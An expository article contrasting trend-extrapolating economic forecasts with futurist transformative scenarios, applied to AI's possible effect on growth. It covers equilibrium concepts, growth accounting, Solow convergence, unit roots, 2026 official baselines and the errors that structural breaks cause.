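# Equilibrium trend forecasts and transformative scenarios in forecasting technological change

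## Two ways of forecasting technological change

Forecasts of technological change predict how a new technology will alter output, work and daily life, usually over years or decades. Since the mid-twentieth century, economists and futurists (people who study possible futures for a living) have used different methods to make them. Economists mostly project past growth in output forward and treat wars, slumps and booms as temporary disturbances. Futurists mostly write scenarios, which describe several possible futures and the events leading to each. They give much of their attention to changes that permanently end the old pattern.

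Artificial intelligence has made this difference more important. Output per person in the United States has grown by roughly 2 percent a year for well over a century, through electrification, the motor car and the computer. One forecaster expects growth to stay near that rate as the economy adopts AI. Another expects AI systems to take over most work, including research, and growth to reach 30 percent a year or more, which economists call explosive growth. After ten years, an economy growing at 2 percent a year is 22 percent larger, while one growing at 30 percent is nearly fourteen times as large. The two forecasters may agree on every fact about present AI systems and still disagree about which past pattern will continue, and about whether the economy tends to return to its trend after leaving it. Better measurements of AI systems will not settle that part of the dispute on their own, because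 it is about method.

### Henderson's contrast

Hazel Henderson (1933–2022) distinguished the two camps more sharply than most. Henderson (1988), *The Politics of the Solar Age*, includes a chart, first published in 1986, that compares the assumptions and forecasting styles of economists and futurists. She was herself involved in the dispute. *Hazel Henderson* (2022), an obituary in Resurgence, describes her as a futurist and "economic iconoclast", and the foreword to the 1988 book records that she called academic economics "a form of brain damage".

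Henderson's case rests on feedback, the process by which a system's output affects what the system does next. In *Building A Win-Win World*, she distinguishes two kinds. Negative feedback damps change, as when a thermostat keeps a room's temperature roughly constant by switching the heating on when the room cools and off when it warms. Positive feedback amplifies change and can push a system into a new form, as when a child or a city grows. She argued that macroeconomics treats the economy as a negative-feedback system when it is a positive-feedback one. In a lecture, *Development Beyond Economism*, she described the worldwide spread of technology, finance, migration and pollution as "circular, interactive, accelerating, and irreversible".

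AI may be subject to both dampening and reinforcing feedback. Rising demand for AI raises the price of chips and electricity, which slows its spread, while AI systems that write software can help build their successors.

Henderson declined to put probabilities on her trends and scenarios because she thought the world system was too interconnected. In an essay for Meer, an online magazine, she objected that economists forecast from prices, which always reflect the past. She wrote that futurists instead explore at least four futures: business as usual, muddling through, positive new directions, and a slide backwards.

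Economists reply that an economy in equilibrium can still grow. In the standard theory of growth, an economy settles on a balanced growth path, along which output and capital grow at the same constant rate. Output on such a path can double every generation. Henderson recognized this when she wrote that Adam Smith's self-balancing system was also "in slow, steady, dynamic growth". It is therefore more accurate to criticize economists for assuming a constant growth rate, or at least constant causes of growth, than for assuming a static world. A technology able to do research might change both the rate and its causes.

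Positive feedback does not prove her case either, because it can produce exponential growth, which is one of the easiest patterns to extrapolate. Her own example is population growth, in which people have children who have children in turn. Henderson herself used the standard projection, from 5.5 billion people in the mid-1990s to 8.5 billion in 2025. The actual figure was about 8.2 billion. She did less well when she relied on transformation alone. In *The Politics of the Solar Age* she called the move to an economy based on renewable resources "inevitable". She set no date, and solar power has since grown very fast, but decades later fossil fuels still supply most of the world's energy.

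### Three meanings of equilibrium

Much of the quarrel comes from a single word that economists use in at least three ways.

Markets are in equilibrium when they clear, meaning that prices have moved until buyers want exactly as much as sellers offer. Henderson was referring to this kind of equilibrium when she told The Sun, a magazine, that the belief in a system "basically in equilibrium" was the most significant falsehood in economics. But not all economists have taken equilibrium for granted. Joseph Schumpeter, the Austrian economist known for his work on innovation, started with an equilibrium he called the circular flow in order to study the forces that break it. *Disequilibrium Economic Dynamics* (Day, 1986) describes the circular flow as a state in which every producer and consumer follows a best plan, profits are zero, and nobody can gain except at someone else's expense.

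In growth theory, equilibrium means the balanced growth path, along which an economy grows at a constant rate over decades. The definition doesn't fix that rate, so a model economy can settle at 2 percent or 6 percent, depending on its inputs.

Statisticians have a related idea, mean reversion, which is the tendency of a series to move back to its average after a shock. A simple version for growth is

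g(t) = m + r × [g(t−1) − m] + e(t)

where g(t) is growth in year t, m is average growth, r is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly shocks fade, and e(t) is the new shock. Suppose that m is 2 percent, r is one half, and a slump takes growth to −2 percent. With no further shocks, growth is 0 the next year, then 1, then 1.5, and so on back towards 2. The growth rate recovers fully. The level of output does not: the yearly shortfalls of 4, 2, 1 and so on add up to about 8 percent of output, and the economy stays that far below its old line for good. People who speak of a "return to trend" often fail to say whether they mean the rate or the level.

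None of these properties implies the others. An economy could grow at 30 percent a year with every market always clearing, or at 2 percent a year for a century with unemployment in most of those years. The financial crash of 2008, which Henderson cited against economic forecasting in Meer, is good evidence that asset prices can be badly wrong but rather weak evidence about growth over fifty years.

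The claim that "the economy will return to equilibrium after AI" is ambiguous. It might mean that displaced workers find new jobs, perhaps at low wages, that growth settles at a constant rate, perhaps a higher one, or that growth falls back to 2 percent. Only the last meaning rules out a lasting acceleration in growth.

### Forecasts, projections and scenarios

A forecast is a claim about what will happen that its author endorses. A projection extends a measured pattern into the future. For example, if output grows at 2 percent a year, it will be about 60 percent higher in 2050 than in 2026. A scenario is a consistent account of one possible future and how it comes about. Forecasts and scenarios may or may not include probabilities. A baseline is the single path that forecasters treat as most likely if nothing unusual happens. Economic baselines are usually projections that their authors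 have adopted as forecasts.

Simon Kuznets, the economist who did much to create the American national accounts, examined that step from projection to forecast when long runs of output data were still new. In *Concepts and Assumptions in Long-Term Projections of National Product*, Kuznets (1954) reserved the word "projection" for statements that rest on tested propositions about the past, which excluded prophecies, utopias and hunches. A projection requires both some order in the past and a link between past and future. Data can establish only the order, and Kuznets called accepting the link "an act of faith".

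Finding a lasting pattern in past growth is already hard. Suppose that output per person grew by an average of 20 percent a decade. If growth was 25 percent in the early decades and 15 percent in the later ones, the average describes no lasting pattern, and a forecaster who extends it will get a different result from one who extends the slowdown. Curves that fit the past about equally well can also give different forecasts. Kuznets proposed fitting three of them to American output from 1870 to 1940: a logarithmic parabola, in which the growth rate itself changes steadily, and the logistic and Gompertz curves, which both flatten towards a ceiling. The three curves give significantly different forecasts when extended to 1980. Kuznets knew of no tested theory of growth, and without one the data gave little basis for choosing between them.

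Kuznets's test for whether to extend a pattern at all was to compare the changes one can foresee with those the pattern has already survived. A trend that lasted through great upheavals deserves more trust than one from a quiet period. He leaned towards continuity. Some contemporaries saw the end of an era when the American land frontier closed, when the income tax was introduced and when free immigration ended, but the basic patterns of national output continued. He called the presumption of continuity a sound instinct, "if only an instinct", and allowed an exception where the evidence of extraordinary change is overpowering.

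Applied to AI, the test gives economists a respectable reason to start from 2 percent growth, since growth has stayed near that rate through several general-purpose technologies. That reason might not hold if machines come to do most of the inventing. This has not happened in any decade on record, so the growth data cannot show whether it would fall within the range of past change.

Kuznets also observed that totals move more steadily than their parts, so a technology can transform an industry while barely affecting national output. But it is easier to put limits on the parts. If Americans eat about 2 pounds of prunes per person each year, and have stayed between 1.5 and 2.5 pounds for fifty years, a projection of 10 pounds looks suspect, because people are familiar enough with prunes to judge what amount is plausible. Total output includes too much for this kind of intuition to work, and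 Kuznets found it difficult to see why changes in it should be limited. The steadiness of total output is therefore not a good enough reason to dismiss explosive growth as absurd.

Kuznets also accepted a condition such as "assuming no war" only when the forecaster thinks war much less likely than continuity. A forecaster therefore can't use the condition to leave the risk of war for the reader to judge. By the same reasoning, an author who forecasts growth assuming no drastic change from AI should tell the reader how likely they think that change is.

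Scenario writing grew out of the study of nuclear war, for which no long data series existed. In the 1950s Herman Kahn, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked largely for the US Air Force, wrote out step by step how a nuclear war might begin and what might follow. Rejeski and Olson (2006), in *Has Futurism Failed?*, trace systematic thinking about the future to the same post-war decades. They write in The Wilson Quarterly that the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 spread worry about America's place in the world well beyond government, though much of the public discussion still relied on informed speculation by elites. Futures studies became a field with its own institutes and methods. Rejeski and Olson, who are sympathetic to the field, judged its results up to 2006 unimpressive.

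Scenarios should face some test, even though some of the people who write them would say that prediction was never the aim. If a set of scenarios leaves out what then happens, it has served the people who planned by it badly. The distinction between predicting and planning still has some merit. Amara and Salancik, in *Forecasting*, held that a scientist predicts in order to test a model, while a futures researcher looks for a model good enough to support a decision. Economists also use forecasts for more than testing theories, and Zarnowitz, in *Forecasting Economic Conditions*, lists reducing uncertainty for planners and influencing opinion among the other uses.

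### Two choices and four combinations

Henderson's contrast combines two choices that a forecaster can make separately. The first is whether to extend a measured trend, and the second is whether to assume that the economy settles on a stable path, either its old one or a new one.

Futurists often extend trends. Kahn later helped found the Hudson Institute, and one of its texts on method calls extrapolation and historical analogy "the most basic, important, useful, and flexible tool we have". It adds that journalists using simple extrapolations have often predicted better than skilled scientists and engineers. Economists can set trends aside and use a model to calculate what a new technology would do. The table gives an invented AI example for each combination.

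| | The economy settles on a stable path | The economy does not settle |
|---|---|---|
| **Extends a measured trend** | US growth stays near 2 percent a year to 2050. AI replaces computers as the main source of productivity gains, and a crash in AI investment lowers growth for only a few years. | The length of task that AI models can complete keeps doubling at its recent rate until AI systems do most AI research. Economic growth then speeds up and goes on speeding up. |
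| **Does not extend a trend** | A model of the tasks that AI can do gives a one-time rise in output over about ten years, after which growth settles down again. | A few firms or governments gain control of AI systems that do most work. Wages stop being the main source of income, and no earlier decade is a guide to what follows. |

Henderson's economists belong in the top left cell of this table and her futurists in the bottom right. Much of the argument about AI falls in the other two cells. Forecasters who extend AI capability trends use the economists' favourite tool, but often conclude, as the futurists do, that change will be transformative. Economists who add up the gains from automating particular tasks still forecast a stable path, though they don't get it by extending a trend.

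Futurists call a stable path that differs from the old one a "new equilibrium". In *Which Energy Future*, Hines (2011) sorts futures into continuation, new equilibrium, collapse and transformation. Continuation is the "official future", the one that people usually consider most likely. Hines applied the scheme to the recession that followed 2008 and thought a return to normal was less and less likely. This was too pessimistic about the growth rate, at least for the United States, where growth averaged a little over 2 percent a year through the 2010s. Hines had a point about the level of output, though, which stayed below pre-crash forecasts.

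The two choices also call for different evidence. Data can help with the first by showing how long a trend has held and through what changes. The second requires explaining what would push the economy back: which inputs become scarce as AI spreads, how quickly their prices rise, and whether AI can find substitutes for them. Two forecasters with the same data will fall in different columns if they answer those questions differently.

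## How an economic baseline is built

Official forecasters get a ten-year growth figure by forecasting the inputs to production, estimating how much the economy could produce with them, and assuming that actual output moves to that amount, rather than by extending the trend in past output. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), a nonpartisan agency that prepares estimates for the US Congress, uses this method. In *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026), CBO projects that real GDP (output after inflation) will grow by an average of 1.8 percent a year from 2027 to 2036. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which makes the official forecasts for the British government's budget, takes similar steps over five years. OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published on 28 October, gives many of the intermediate figures.

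### From workers and machines to output

The accounting behind such a projection fits on one line:

output growth = TFP growth + (capital share × capital growth) + (labour share × labour growth)

The capital share is the part of national income that goes to the owners of buildings, machines and software, roughly a third in rich countries. The labour share is the other two thirds. Economists use these shares as weights because, in a competitive market, each input earns what it adds to output. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that the measured amounts of capital and labour do not explain. It includes better technology, better management and measurement errors.

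Suppose that TFP grows by 1 percent a year, capital by 2 percent and labour by half a percent. Then output growth is

1.0 + (1/3 × 2.0) + (2/3 × 0.5) = 2.0 percent

Labour is the easiest of the three to forecast, since most of the people who will be working in ten years are already alive. The forecaster starts from the adult population, then estimates what share of it will work or look for work, and for how many hours. The OBR expects the British adult population to grow from 56.8 million in 2026 to 58.4 million in 2031. As that population ages, it expects the share in the labour force to fall from 63½ to 63¼ percent by 2030 and the average working week from 32 hours to 31¾. Growth in labour supply therefore slows from about three quarters of a percent in 2026 to about a third of a percent a year.

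Immigration is the input that forecasters get wrong. CBO expects the US population to grow by an average of 0.3 percent a year over the next decade, half the rate it forecast a year earlier (Fortune, 2026). If labour force growth also fell by 0.3 percentage points, output growth under the formula would fall by 0.2 points.

Next year's capital stock is this year's stock, minus what wears out, plus what firms and governments invest. Investment depends on taxes, interest rates and government borrowing. Heavy public borrowing leaves less saving to pay for private projects, which economists call crowding out. In a paper on its methods, CBO (2026) treats crowding out together with interest rates and the user cost of capital, which is what it costs a firm to hold a machine for a year.

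Forecasting total factor productivity (TFP) takes the most judgement. Statisticians can't observe it directly, so they subtract the contributions of capital and labour from output growth and call the remainder TFP growth. Forecasters then extend a past rate, adjusted for anything they think will change it. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) forecasts that trend TFP growth will reach 0.8 percent in 2030, and calls this a highly uncertain judgement.

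Estimates of past growth can also change. In September 2026 the UK's Office for National Statistics revised its estimate of growth in output per hour from 2010 to 2024 from 0.4 to 1.0 percent a year. Its estimate of output hardly changed, but it found that people took more holiday than the old surveys implied, so the same output had needed fewer hours. The new figures came too late for the October forecast. A British forecaster who extends the recent trend in output per hour will now use a rate more than twice as high, although the estimate of growth in output per worker, which matters more for incomes and tax receipts, rose only from 0.6 to 0.7 percent.

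The growth of potential output, the amount an economy can produce without pushing up inflation, is the sum of the three contributions. In the British forecast, labour supply adds about a third of a percent a year in the medium term. Productivity growth, meaning TFP growth plus the gain from giving each worker more capital, reaches 1.1 percent in 2031, which brings the total to nearly 1½ percent.

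The last step connects potential output to actual output. OBR estimates that British GDP is just over 1 percent below potential, and expects this shortfall, the output gap, to widen before closing by 2031. In its forecast, unemployment peaks just above 5 percent and then falls to 4.1 percent, OBR's estimate of the equilibrium rate. GDP grows by an average of 1¾ percent a year after 2027, a little faster than potential output, because idle workers and equipment come back into use.

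Forecasters have good reason to expect an output gap to close, since central banks tend to cut interest rates when there is slack, and firms find it easier to hire. But once they assume that it closes, the state of the economy today has little influence on growth in the final years of the forecast, which depends almost entirely on the assumed paths of labour, capital and TFP. A forecaster who expects AI to matter in ten years has to include its effect in one of those three paths.

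Baselines also hold some policies constant. Lawder and Cowan report for Reuters that CBO's February outlook keeps the tax, spending and tariff policies of early December in place for a decade. The October edition of the International Monetary Fund's twice-yearly *World Economic Outlook* (2026) similarly assumes that governments maintain their established policies. Kuznets's rule is that a forecaster may assume away a possibility only when it is unlikely, and ten years of unchanged tariffs would be hard to defend on that basis. CBO's justification is instead that Congress wants to know where its present laws lead, and treating the baseline as a plain forecast goes beyond that purpose.

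### Why the model economy goes back to its path

In the worked example capital grew by 2 percent, the same rate as output. That was no accident. If capital grew faster than output for ever, each new machine would add less and less. If it grew more slowly, machines would become scarce and investment would pay better. The only rate that can last is the one at which the two keep pace, and with the numbers above it is

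(TFP growth ÷ labour share) + labour growth = (1.0 ÷ 2/3) + 0.5 = 2.0 percent

This is the balanced growth path of the model that the American economist Robert Solow published in 1956. In the model, the first term, 1.5 percent, is technology growth, the rate at which better technology raises the effective work of each worker. It is larger than TFP growth because a more productive economy also saves and invests more, and so accumulates more capital.

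The economy moves back to the path because capital has diminishing returns. Suppose that a war destroys a tenth of the capital stock. Output falls by only about 3½ percent, because capital has a weight of one third. Output per unit of capital therefore rises by about 7 percent. If people keep investing the same share of output, investment per unit of capital also rises by about 7 percent.

On the balanced path investment has to cover three things each year: depreciation, the equipment of additional workers, and the equipment that better technology calls for. Put depreciation at 6 percent of capital, population growth at 0.5 and technology growth at 1.5, and investment comes to 8 percent of the capital stock. After the war it is roughly 8½ percent. Capital then grows about half a point faster than it would on the path, which closes a twentieth of the ten-percent gap in the first year. Near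 the path, the general result is

speed of return = (1 − capital share) × (population growth + technology growth + depreciation)

= 2/3 × (0.5 + 1.5 + 6.0) = 5.3 percent of the remaining gap each year

At that speed, half the gap closes in 13 years and three quarters in 26. An output gap closes much faster, in about five years by the OBR's estimate, because idle workers can return to existing offices without waiting decades for new ones to be built. Economists describe both adjustments as a return to equilibrium, so they are easy to confuse, but only the output gap has time to close within a ten-year projection.

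The same arithmetic applies to an investment boom, such as the present one in data centres. Suppose a country permanently raises the share of output it invests by a tenth, for example from 20 to 22 percent. Growth rises by about a quarter of a percentage point at first, then settles back to 2 percent. Output ends up about 5 percent above its old path, with half of that gain arriving in the first 13 years. In Solow's model, more investment raises the level of output, but only faster growth in technology or in the number of workers permanently raises its growth rate.

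Solow's model does not explain where technology growth comes from, so the forecaster has to supply the rate. With TFP growth of nearly 20 percent a year, the economy in the example above would settle at 30 percent growth and return to that rate after every disturbance. But nobody has measured sustained TFP growth anywhere near 20 percent in a large economy, so a forecaster who extrapolates from the historical record will not assume that rate.

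AI might also slow the economy's return to its growth path. The speed of return depends on one minus the capital share, which represents the part of production that needs people. If machines took over enough work to raise the capital share from one third to two thirds, and the other rates stayed the same, the speed would halve and closing half the gap would take 26 years. As the capital share approached one, the speed would fall towards zero. Each new machine would then add about as much output as the one before, and growth would depend on how much of its output the economy reinvested in machines. Solow's result therefore relies on production continuing to need human labour, an assumption that was safe in 1956 but is now disputed.

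### Does output return to its old line?

A statistician can ask, without any theory of capital, whether output returns to its earlier trend after a bad year or continues from its new, lower level.

A series that climbs back is trend-stationary, which means that it fluctuates around a fixed line. A series that carries on from wherever it finds itself has a unit root. The simplest example of the second kind is

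y(t) = y(t−1) + m + e(t)

where y(t) is the logarithm of output in year t, and m and e(t) are again average growth and the year's shock. The name comes from the number in front of last year's output, which is exactly one, so that nothing from the past fades. The table follows a shock that puts output 4 percent below its line when average growth is 2 percent. In the trend-stationary case, half of the remaining gap closes each year.

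| Years after the shock | Trend-stationary: distance from old line | Trend-stationary: growth that year | Unit root: distance from old line | Unit root: growth that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4% | −2% | −4% | −2% |
| 1 | −2% | 4% | −4% | 2% |
| 2 | −1% | 3% | −4% | 2% |
| 3 | −0.5% | 2.5% | −4% | 2% |
| 10 | about 0 | 2% | −4% | 2% |

Forecasters who accept the first account predict a rebound after every slump, while those who accept the second predict ordinary growth and treat the lost output as permanent. The mean-reverting growth equation in the previous section follows the second account.

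The choice between a trend-stationary and a unit-root model also affects how uncertain long-range forecasts are. If a typical yearly shock is 2 percent of output, the typical forecast error in the trend-stationary case never gets much above 2.3 percent, however distant the forecast year. With a unit root, the shocks accumulate, so the typical error is about 6 percent after ten years and 10 percent after twenty-five.

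Most economists assumed that the economy fluctuated around a fixed trend line until 1982, when Charles Nelson and Charles Plosser tested fourteen long annual series for the United States, including output, employment, wages and prices. They could not rule out a unit root in any series except the unemployment rate. This challenged the view that recessions are temporary departures from a steady trend, because it suggested that much of a recession's effect is permanent.

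But failing to reject a unit root is weak evidence that one exists. A series that closes 5 percent of the gap to its trend each year, as capital does in Solow's model, looks almost the same over a century as one that closes none of it. Pierre Perron showed in 1989 that the finding also depends on how one treats the crash of 1929. When he allowed the trend to shift once, in 1929, he could reject a unit root for most of the same series. On his account, output returns to a trend that shifts on rare occasions, and a forecaster who misses a shift can be wrong for years.

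Official forecasters decide shock by shock whether the effects will fade or last. The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) cut its growth forecast for 2027 from about 1½ percent to 1 percent because energy prices and interest rates had risen since March. It still expects GDP in 2030 to be about what it had forecast before, so it treats the energy shock as one that fades completely. In the same forecast, it treats the surprisingly strong growth of early 2026 as structural and raises the starting level of potential output. This is the main reason its forecast for GDP per person in 2030 is 0.7 percent higher than in March. Both decisions may be right, but neither is the result of a statistical test.

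Growth returns to 2 percent in both halves of the table, whether or not the lost output comes back. If AI made the economy 10 percent more productive over a few years and then stopped improving, we would not expect that gain to fade, so the unit-root account fits better. But growth would still return to its earlier rate. AI can speed up growth permanently only by raising m, the average growth rate. Neither account allows m to change, so resolving the debate over unit roots would not settle whether AI could have this effect.

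### AI in the baselines of 2026

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) counts AI as a gain in total factor productivity. Its February 2026 outlook adds 0.1 of a percentage point a year to productivity growth from 2026 to 2036, according to the American Enterprise Institute, because it expects firms to use generative AI more widely. Compounded over ten years, that makes output 1 percent higher in 2036 than it would be without AI, the same figure Fortune reports from the outlook. CBO expects the slow growth of an ageing labour force to offset some of this gain, and CBO (2026), in its account of the economy to 2028, adds the fall in immigration. After these effects, CBO expects growth of 1.8 percent, compared with the Trump administration's forecast of 3.0 percent.

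The OBR's central forecast of October 2026 allows for twice as much, with AI adding 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth by the medium term, close to a fifth of the 1.1 percent growth it expects in 2031. The OBR describes the scale and timing of the effect as highly uncertain. It had already become more pessimistic about productivity for other reasons. Moore reported in *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast* that the November 2025 forecast put trend productivity growth at 1 percent or lower in every year to 2030.

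British data so far give the OBR little reason to go further. In September 2026, 30 percent of firms reported using some form of AI, up from 15 percent two years earlier. Output per worker in information and communication grew at an annual rate of 7.6 percent between late 2024 and mid-2026, compared with 5.6 percent in the years before the pandemic. Faster growth is what one would expect if AI were helping, but growth also rose in hotels and restaurants, from 1.1 to 3.2 percent, and few people would attribute that to AI.

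The IMF, by contrast, counts the boom in spending on chips and data centres in its baseline but leaves out a resulting boost to productivity. The boom is already large. World trade grew by 8.3 percent between 2023 and 2025, and would have grown by only 4.6 percent without AI goods, the IMF's chief economist Silvana Tenreyro told reporters in October. According to the IMF's *Press Briefing Transcript* (2026), from July, the baseline has the AI cycle slowing from its current pace "with no exogenous boost to productivity", meaning none that the forecasters put in from outside the model. In October Tenreyro again described a baseline in which the boom fades over time, and kept lasting productivity gains for a separate scenario, as Cyprus Mail's *AI boom bolstered growth in global trade, benefiting China and India* (2026) reported. That baseline has the world economy growing by 3.1 percent in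 2026 and 3.4 percent in 2027, and the United States by 2.3 percent in both years, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

In *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong*, IMF managing director Georgieva (2026) explains the thinking behind this. She calls the present boom a demand shock. People are buying more, which raises output relative to potential, but the effect can fade. A productivity gain would be a supply shock, which raises potential itself. She thinks such a gain could add about half a percentage point a year to world growth over the next decade. The October outlook was more cautious. According to a passage quoted in Business Standard's *Global economy nears limits of resilience as energy squeeze persists*, whether the boom turns into faster productivity growth "remains to be seen".

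The most hopeful figures come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. It estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points a year to their productivity growth, as Financial Express' *How AI could boost global growth* reported in October 2026. This range describes what AI could do and should not be read as part of the OECD's baseline. The OECD's chief economist, Stefano Scarpetta, warned of "a large gap between exposure and actual use", since firms still make limited use of AI in their core work.

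| Forecaster, 2026 | Effect of AI on yearly growth | Place in the forecast | Extra output if the effect lasted ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBO, February | 0.1 point, productivity | Baseline | 1.0% |
| OBR, October | 0.2 point, productivity | Baseline | 2.0% |
| IMF, July | No added productivity boost | Baseline | None |
| IMF, October | About 0.5 point, world output | Possible gain | 5.1% |
| OECD, October | 0.4 to 1.2 points, productivity | Possible gain | 4.1% to 12.7% |

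The gap between the baselines and the possible gains is wide, although all of these bodies follow the same literature, much of which estimates AI's gains task by task. Part of the gap reflects timing, because firms have to reorganise before a new technology makes them more productive. Part of it reflects institutional caution, because a budget office that assumes a productivity boom that never comes will have told its government it could afford things it cannot. The OBR estimates that British government borrowing could be about £50 billion lower by 2030–31 if productivity growth were half a percentage point higher than forecast, and about £40 billion higher if it were half a point lower.

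Even the top of the OECD's range would produce a familiar growth forecast. If CBO replaced its 0.1 with the OECD's 1.2, US growth would be 2.9 percent a year, slightly less than the administration already expects.

Forecasters treat the downside more fully because they have seen investment booms collapse before and know roughly how to model a collapse. In one IMF scenario, disappointment over profits or productivity causes a sharp fall in AI investment and share prices, leaving world output 1.1 percent lower and US output 1.8 percent lower by 2028, according to *IMF flags risks from AI slump, West Asia war and rising debt* (2026). An IMF official said even this would probably not cause a global recession.

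Published uncertainty ranges are also biased towards the familiar. The OBR gives a one-in-five chance that British growth in 2027 will exceed 2¼ percent, and a similar chance that the economy will shrink. It bases these odds on its past forecast errors, assuming future errors will be similar in size, but warns that the real risks are likely to differ from those of the past. Its record begins in 2010 and covers a pandemic and two energy shocks, but no technology that raised national growth by several percentage points. A range based on those errors can show how often ordinary forecasts go wrong, but not how likely explosive growth is.

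## What happens to a forecast when the equilibrium moves

A baseline assumes that output returns to its long-run path, which the forecaster has to estimate from past data. If the path has since shifted, the forecast returns to the old one. In the 1990s the econometricians David Hendry and Michael Clements found that such forecasts repeatedly miss in the same direction, and that new data alone do not correct them.

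Economists call a lasting shift of this kind a structural break. Most other faults in a model do less harm. If a forecaster leaves out the oil price, for example, the forecasts lose some precision, but they are too high about as often as too low as long as oil keeps fluctuating around the same average price. Hendry and Clements traced errors that repeatedly fall on the same side mainly to shifts in averages, and showed that even a model that described the past perfectly will make these errors when an average shifts. The Economics Observatory, a British website where economists explain research to the public, gives the same explanation, using a long-run unemployment rate of 5 percent as its example of an average that can move.

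### How the error arises

Measure output as a percentage above or below its old path, and ignore random shocks. Each year the economy closes a share λ of the gap between output and its path. Then the path jumps by δ and the forecaster doesn't notice. Let x be output's distance from the old path on the day of the forecast. The forecaster expects that distance to shrink, so for h years ahead

forecast = x × (1 − λ)^h

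In fact output is closing its gap to the new path, which lies δ higher, so

outcome = δ + (x − δ) × (1 − λ)^h

Subtracting the first line from the second gives

error = δ × [1 − (1 − λ)^h]

The error does not depend on the starting position x, so it is the same from every later starting date. If the equilibrium jumps by 10 percent and a fifth of the gap closes each year, a five-year forecast is too low by 10 × (1 − 0.8^5) = 6.7 percent. The table shows the same forecast made at later dates, with all figures in percent above the old path.

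| Date of forecast | Output on that date | Forecast for five years later | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the jump | 0 | 0 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 5 years after | 6.7 | 2.2 | 8.9 | 6.7 |
| 10 years after | 8.9 | 2.9 | 9.6 | 6.7 |

In the second row, the forecaster sees output well above the old path, takes this for a boom and expects it to fade. If the path itself rises by 2 percent a year, the forecaster predicts growth of 1.1 percent a year, but output grows by 2.4 percent.

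New data correct the forecaster's estimate of current output, but the error comes from assuming the wrong future path. Re-estimating that path reduces the error only slowly. Adding ten years of data from after a break to fifty years from before it moves an estimated average only a sixth of the way to its new value.

The formula also works for growth rates, with λ equal to 1 − r in the mean-reverting growth equation. If average growth rises from 2 to 3 percent and half of any deviation fades each year, a forecaster who still assumes an average of 2 percent will make five-year-ahead forecasts that are each almost a full point too low. On a chart, the successive forecasts stick out from the line of outcomes like spines, each bending back towards the old average. Timberlake, which sells forecasting software, calls this a hedgehog graph and shows one for the OBR's forecasts of British productivity.

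### Remedies and their price

A forecaster can instead extend the latest change in output. Five years after the jump, output's latest annual growth is 0.8 points faster than the old path's. Extending that for another five years puts output 10.8 percent above the old path, which is 1.9 percent too high but a much smaller error than the 6.7 percent miss. This method does badly when the equilibrium has not moved. If one unusual year raises output by 2 percent, most of the gain will fade. A forecaster who relies on reversion will expect that, but one who extends the latest growth will add 2 points a year for five years and end up about 11 percent too high.

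Another remedy is to correct the intercept, the constant term in the forecasting equation. After the jump, each one-year forecast is 2 percent too low. Adding 2 points to the intercept in every year raises the five-year forecast by 6.7 percent, which removes the whole error. But if the 2 percent miss was due to chance, the same correction creates a 6.7 percent error where there would have been none. A forecaster who wants to keep squared errors small should therefore multiply the full correction by the probability that the miss will last. If that probability is one in four, a quarter of the full correction is best.

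Forecasters can also drop old data, so that their estimates reflect a new average sooner, but this leaves fewer years to average out chance variation. If growth typically swings by 2 points from year to year, forecasters can estimate its average to within about 0.3 of a point with fifty years of data, but only to within about 0.6 with ten.

American data show how a short window can mislead. CBO (2023) estimates that potential output per member of the labour force grew 2.3 percent a year from 1950 to 1973 and 0.7 percent a year from 1974 to 1981. A forecaster in 1982 with these figures would have projected 0.7 percent using only the years since 1974, or 1.9 percent using the average since 1950. The rate from 1982 to 1990 was 1.6 percent, so the longer window would have given the better forecast, even though growth slowed partway through it.

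### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas gave a reason to expect such breaks. People act on what they think governments will do, so a relation that economists measure under one policy may not hold under another. In the data of the 1960s, low unemployment went with high inflation, and some economists concluded that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. When inflation rose in the 1970s, workers and firms came to expect it and built it into wages and prices, and unemployment rose too. Likewise, people who expect AI to take their jobs may change how much they save, what they study and when they retire, but forecasters estimate these choices from data on people who did not expect that.

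Many economists responded by building models from things they hoped would stay constant, such as people's preferences and the available technology. In *Fixed Models in a Changing World*, Tabor objects that most of these models still assume a fixed structure, in which every movement comes from shocks around a single steady state. Researchers who looked for breaks in the relation between unemployment and inflation often found several, with a different slope in periods of high inflation than in periods of credible inflation targets. In forecasts about AI, technology might not stay constant either.

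### American productivity after 1973 and 1995

CBO's reviews of its own forecasts let us test this on real breaks in productivity growth. *CBO's Economic Forecasting Record* (CBO 2023) reports that output per hour in American nonfarm businesses grew by 2.8 percent a year in the 25 years before 1974, by about 1.5 percent a year from then until the mid-1990s, and by more than 3 percent a year for nearly a decade after that. The table shows CBO's projections of average growth in total output around both breaks, taken from an earlier edition of the record (CBO 2002).

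| Year of projection | Years covered | Projected growth | Actual growth | Error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 1976–1980 | 5.7% | 3.8% | 1.9 too high |
| 1977 | 1977–1981 | 5.3% | 3.1% | 2.2 too high |
| 1978 | 1978–1982 | 4.8% | 1.8% | 3.0 too high |
| 1980 | 1980–1984 | 2.4% | 2.2% | 0.2 too high |
| 1993 | 1993–1997 | 2.8% | 3.5% | 0.7 too low |
| 1995 | 1995–1999 | 2.4% | 3.8% | 1.4 too low |
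| 1996 | 1996–2000 | 2.0% | 4.1% | 2.1 too low |

CBO published its first forecast in 1976, when the productivity slowdown was already about two years old. A 2017 CBO evaluation says that both CBO and the administration appear to have expected productivity growth to move back towards its earlier post-war trend. Over the next four years CBO cut its five-year projection by more than half, and its 1980 projection was nearly right.

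The productivity slowdown explains only part of the early errors, since it took 1.3 points off growth and the projections from 1976 to 1979 were 1.9 to 3.0 points too high. CBO presented those projections as targets for the economy, and they left out the recessions of the early 1980s. The Blue Chip consensus, an average of about fifty private forecasts, was not a target, but its 1979 forecast was still 1.6 points too high, though the period it covered also included the recessions.

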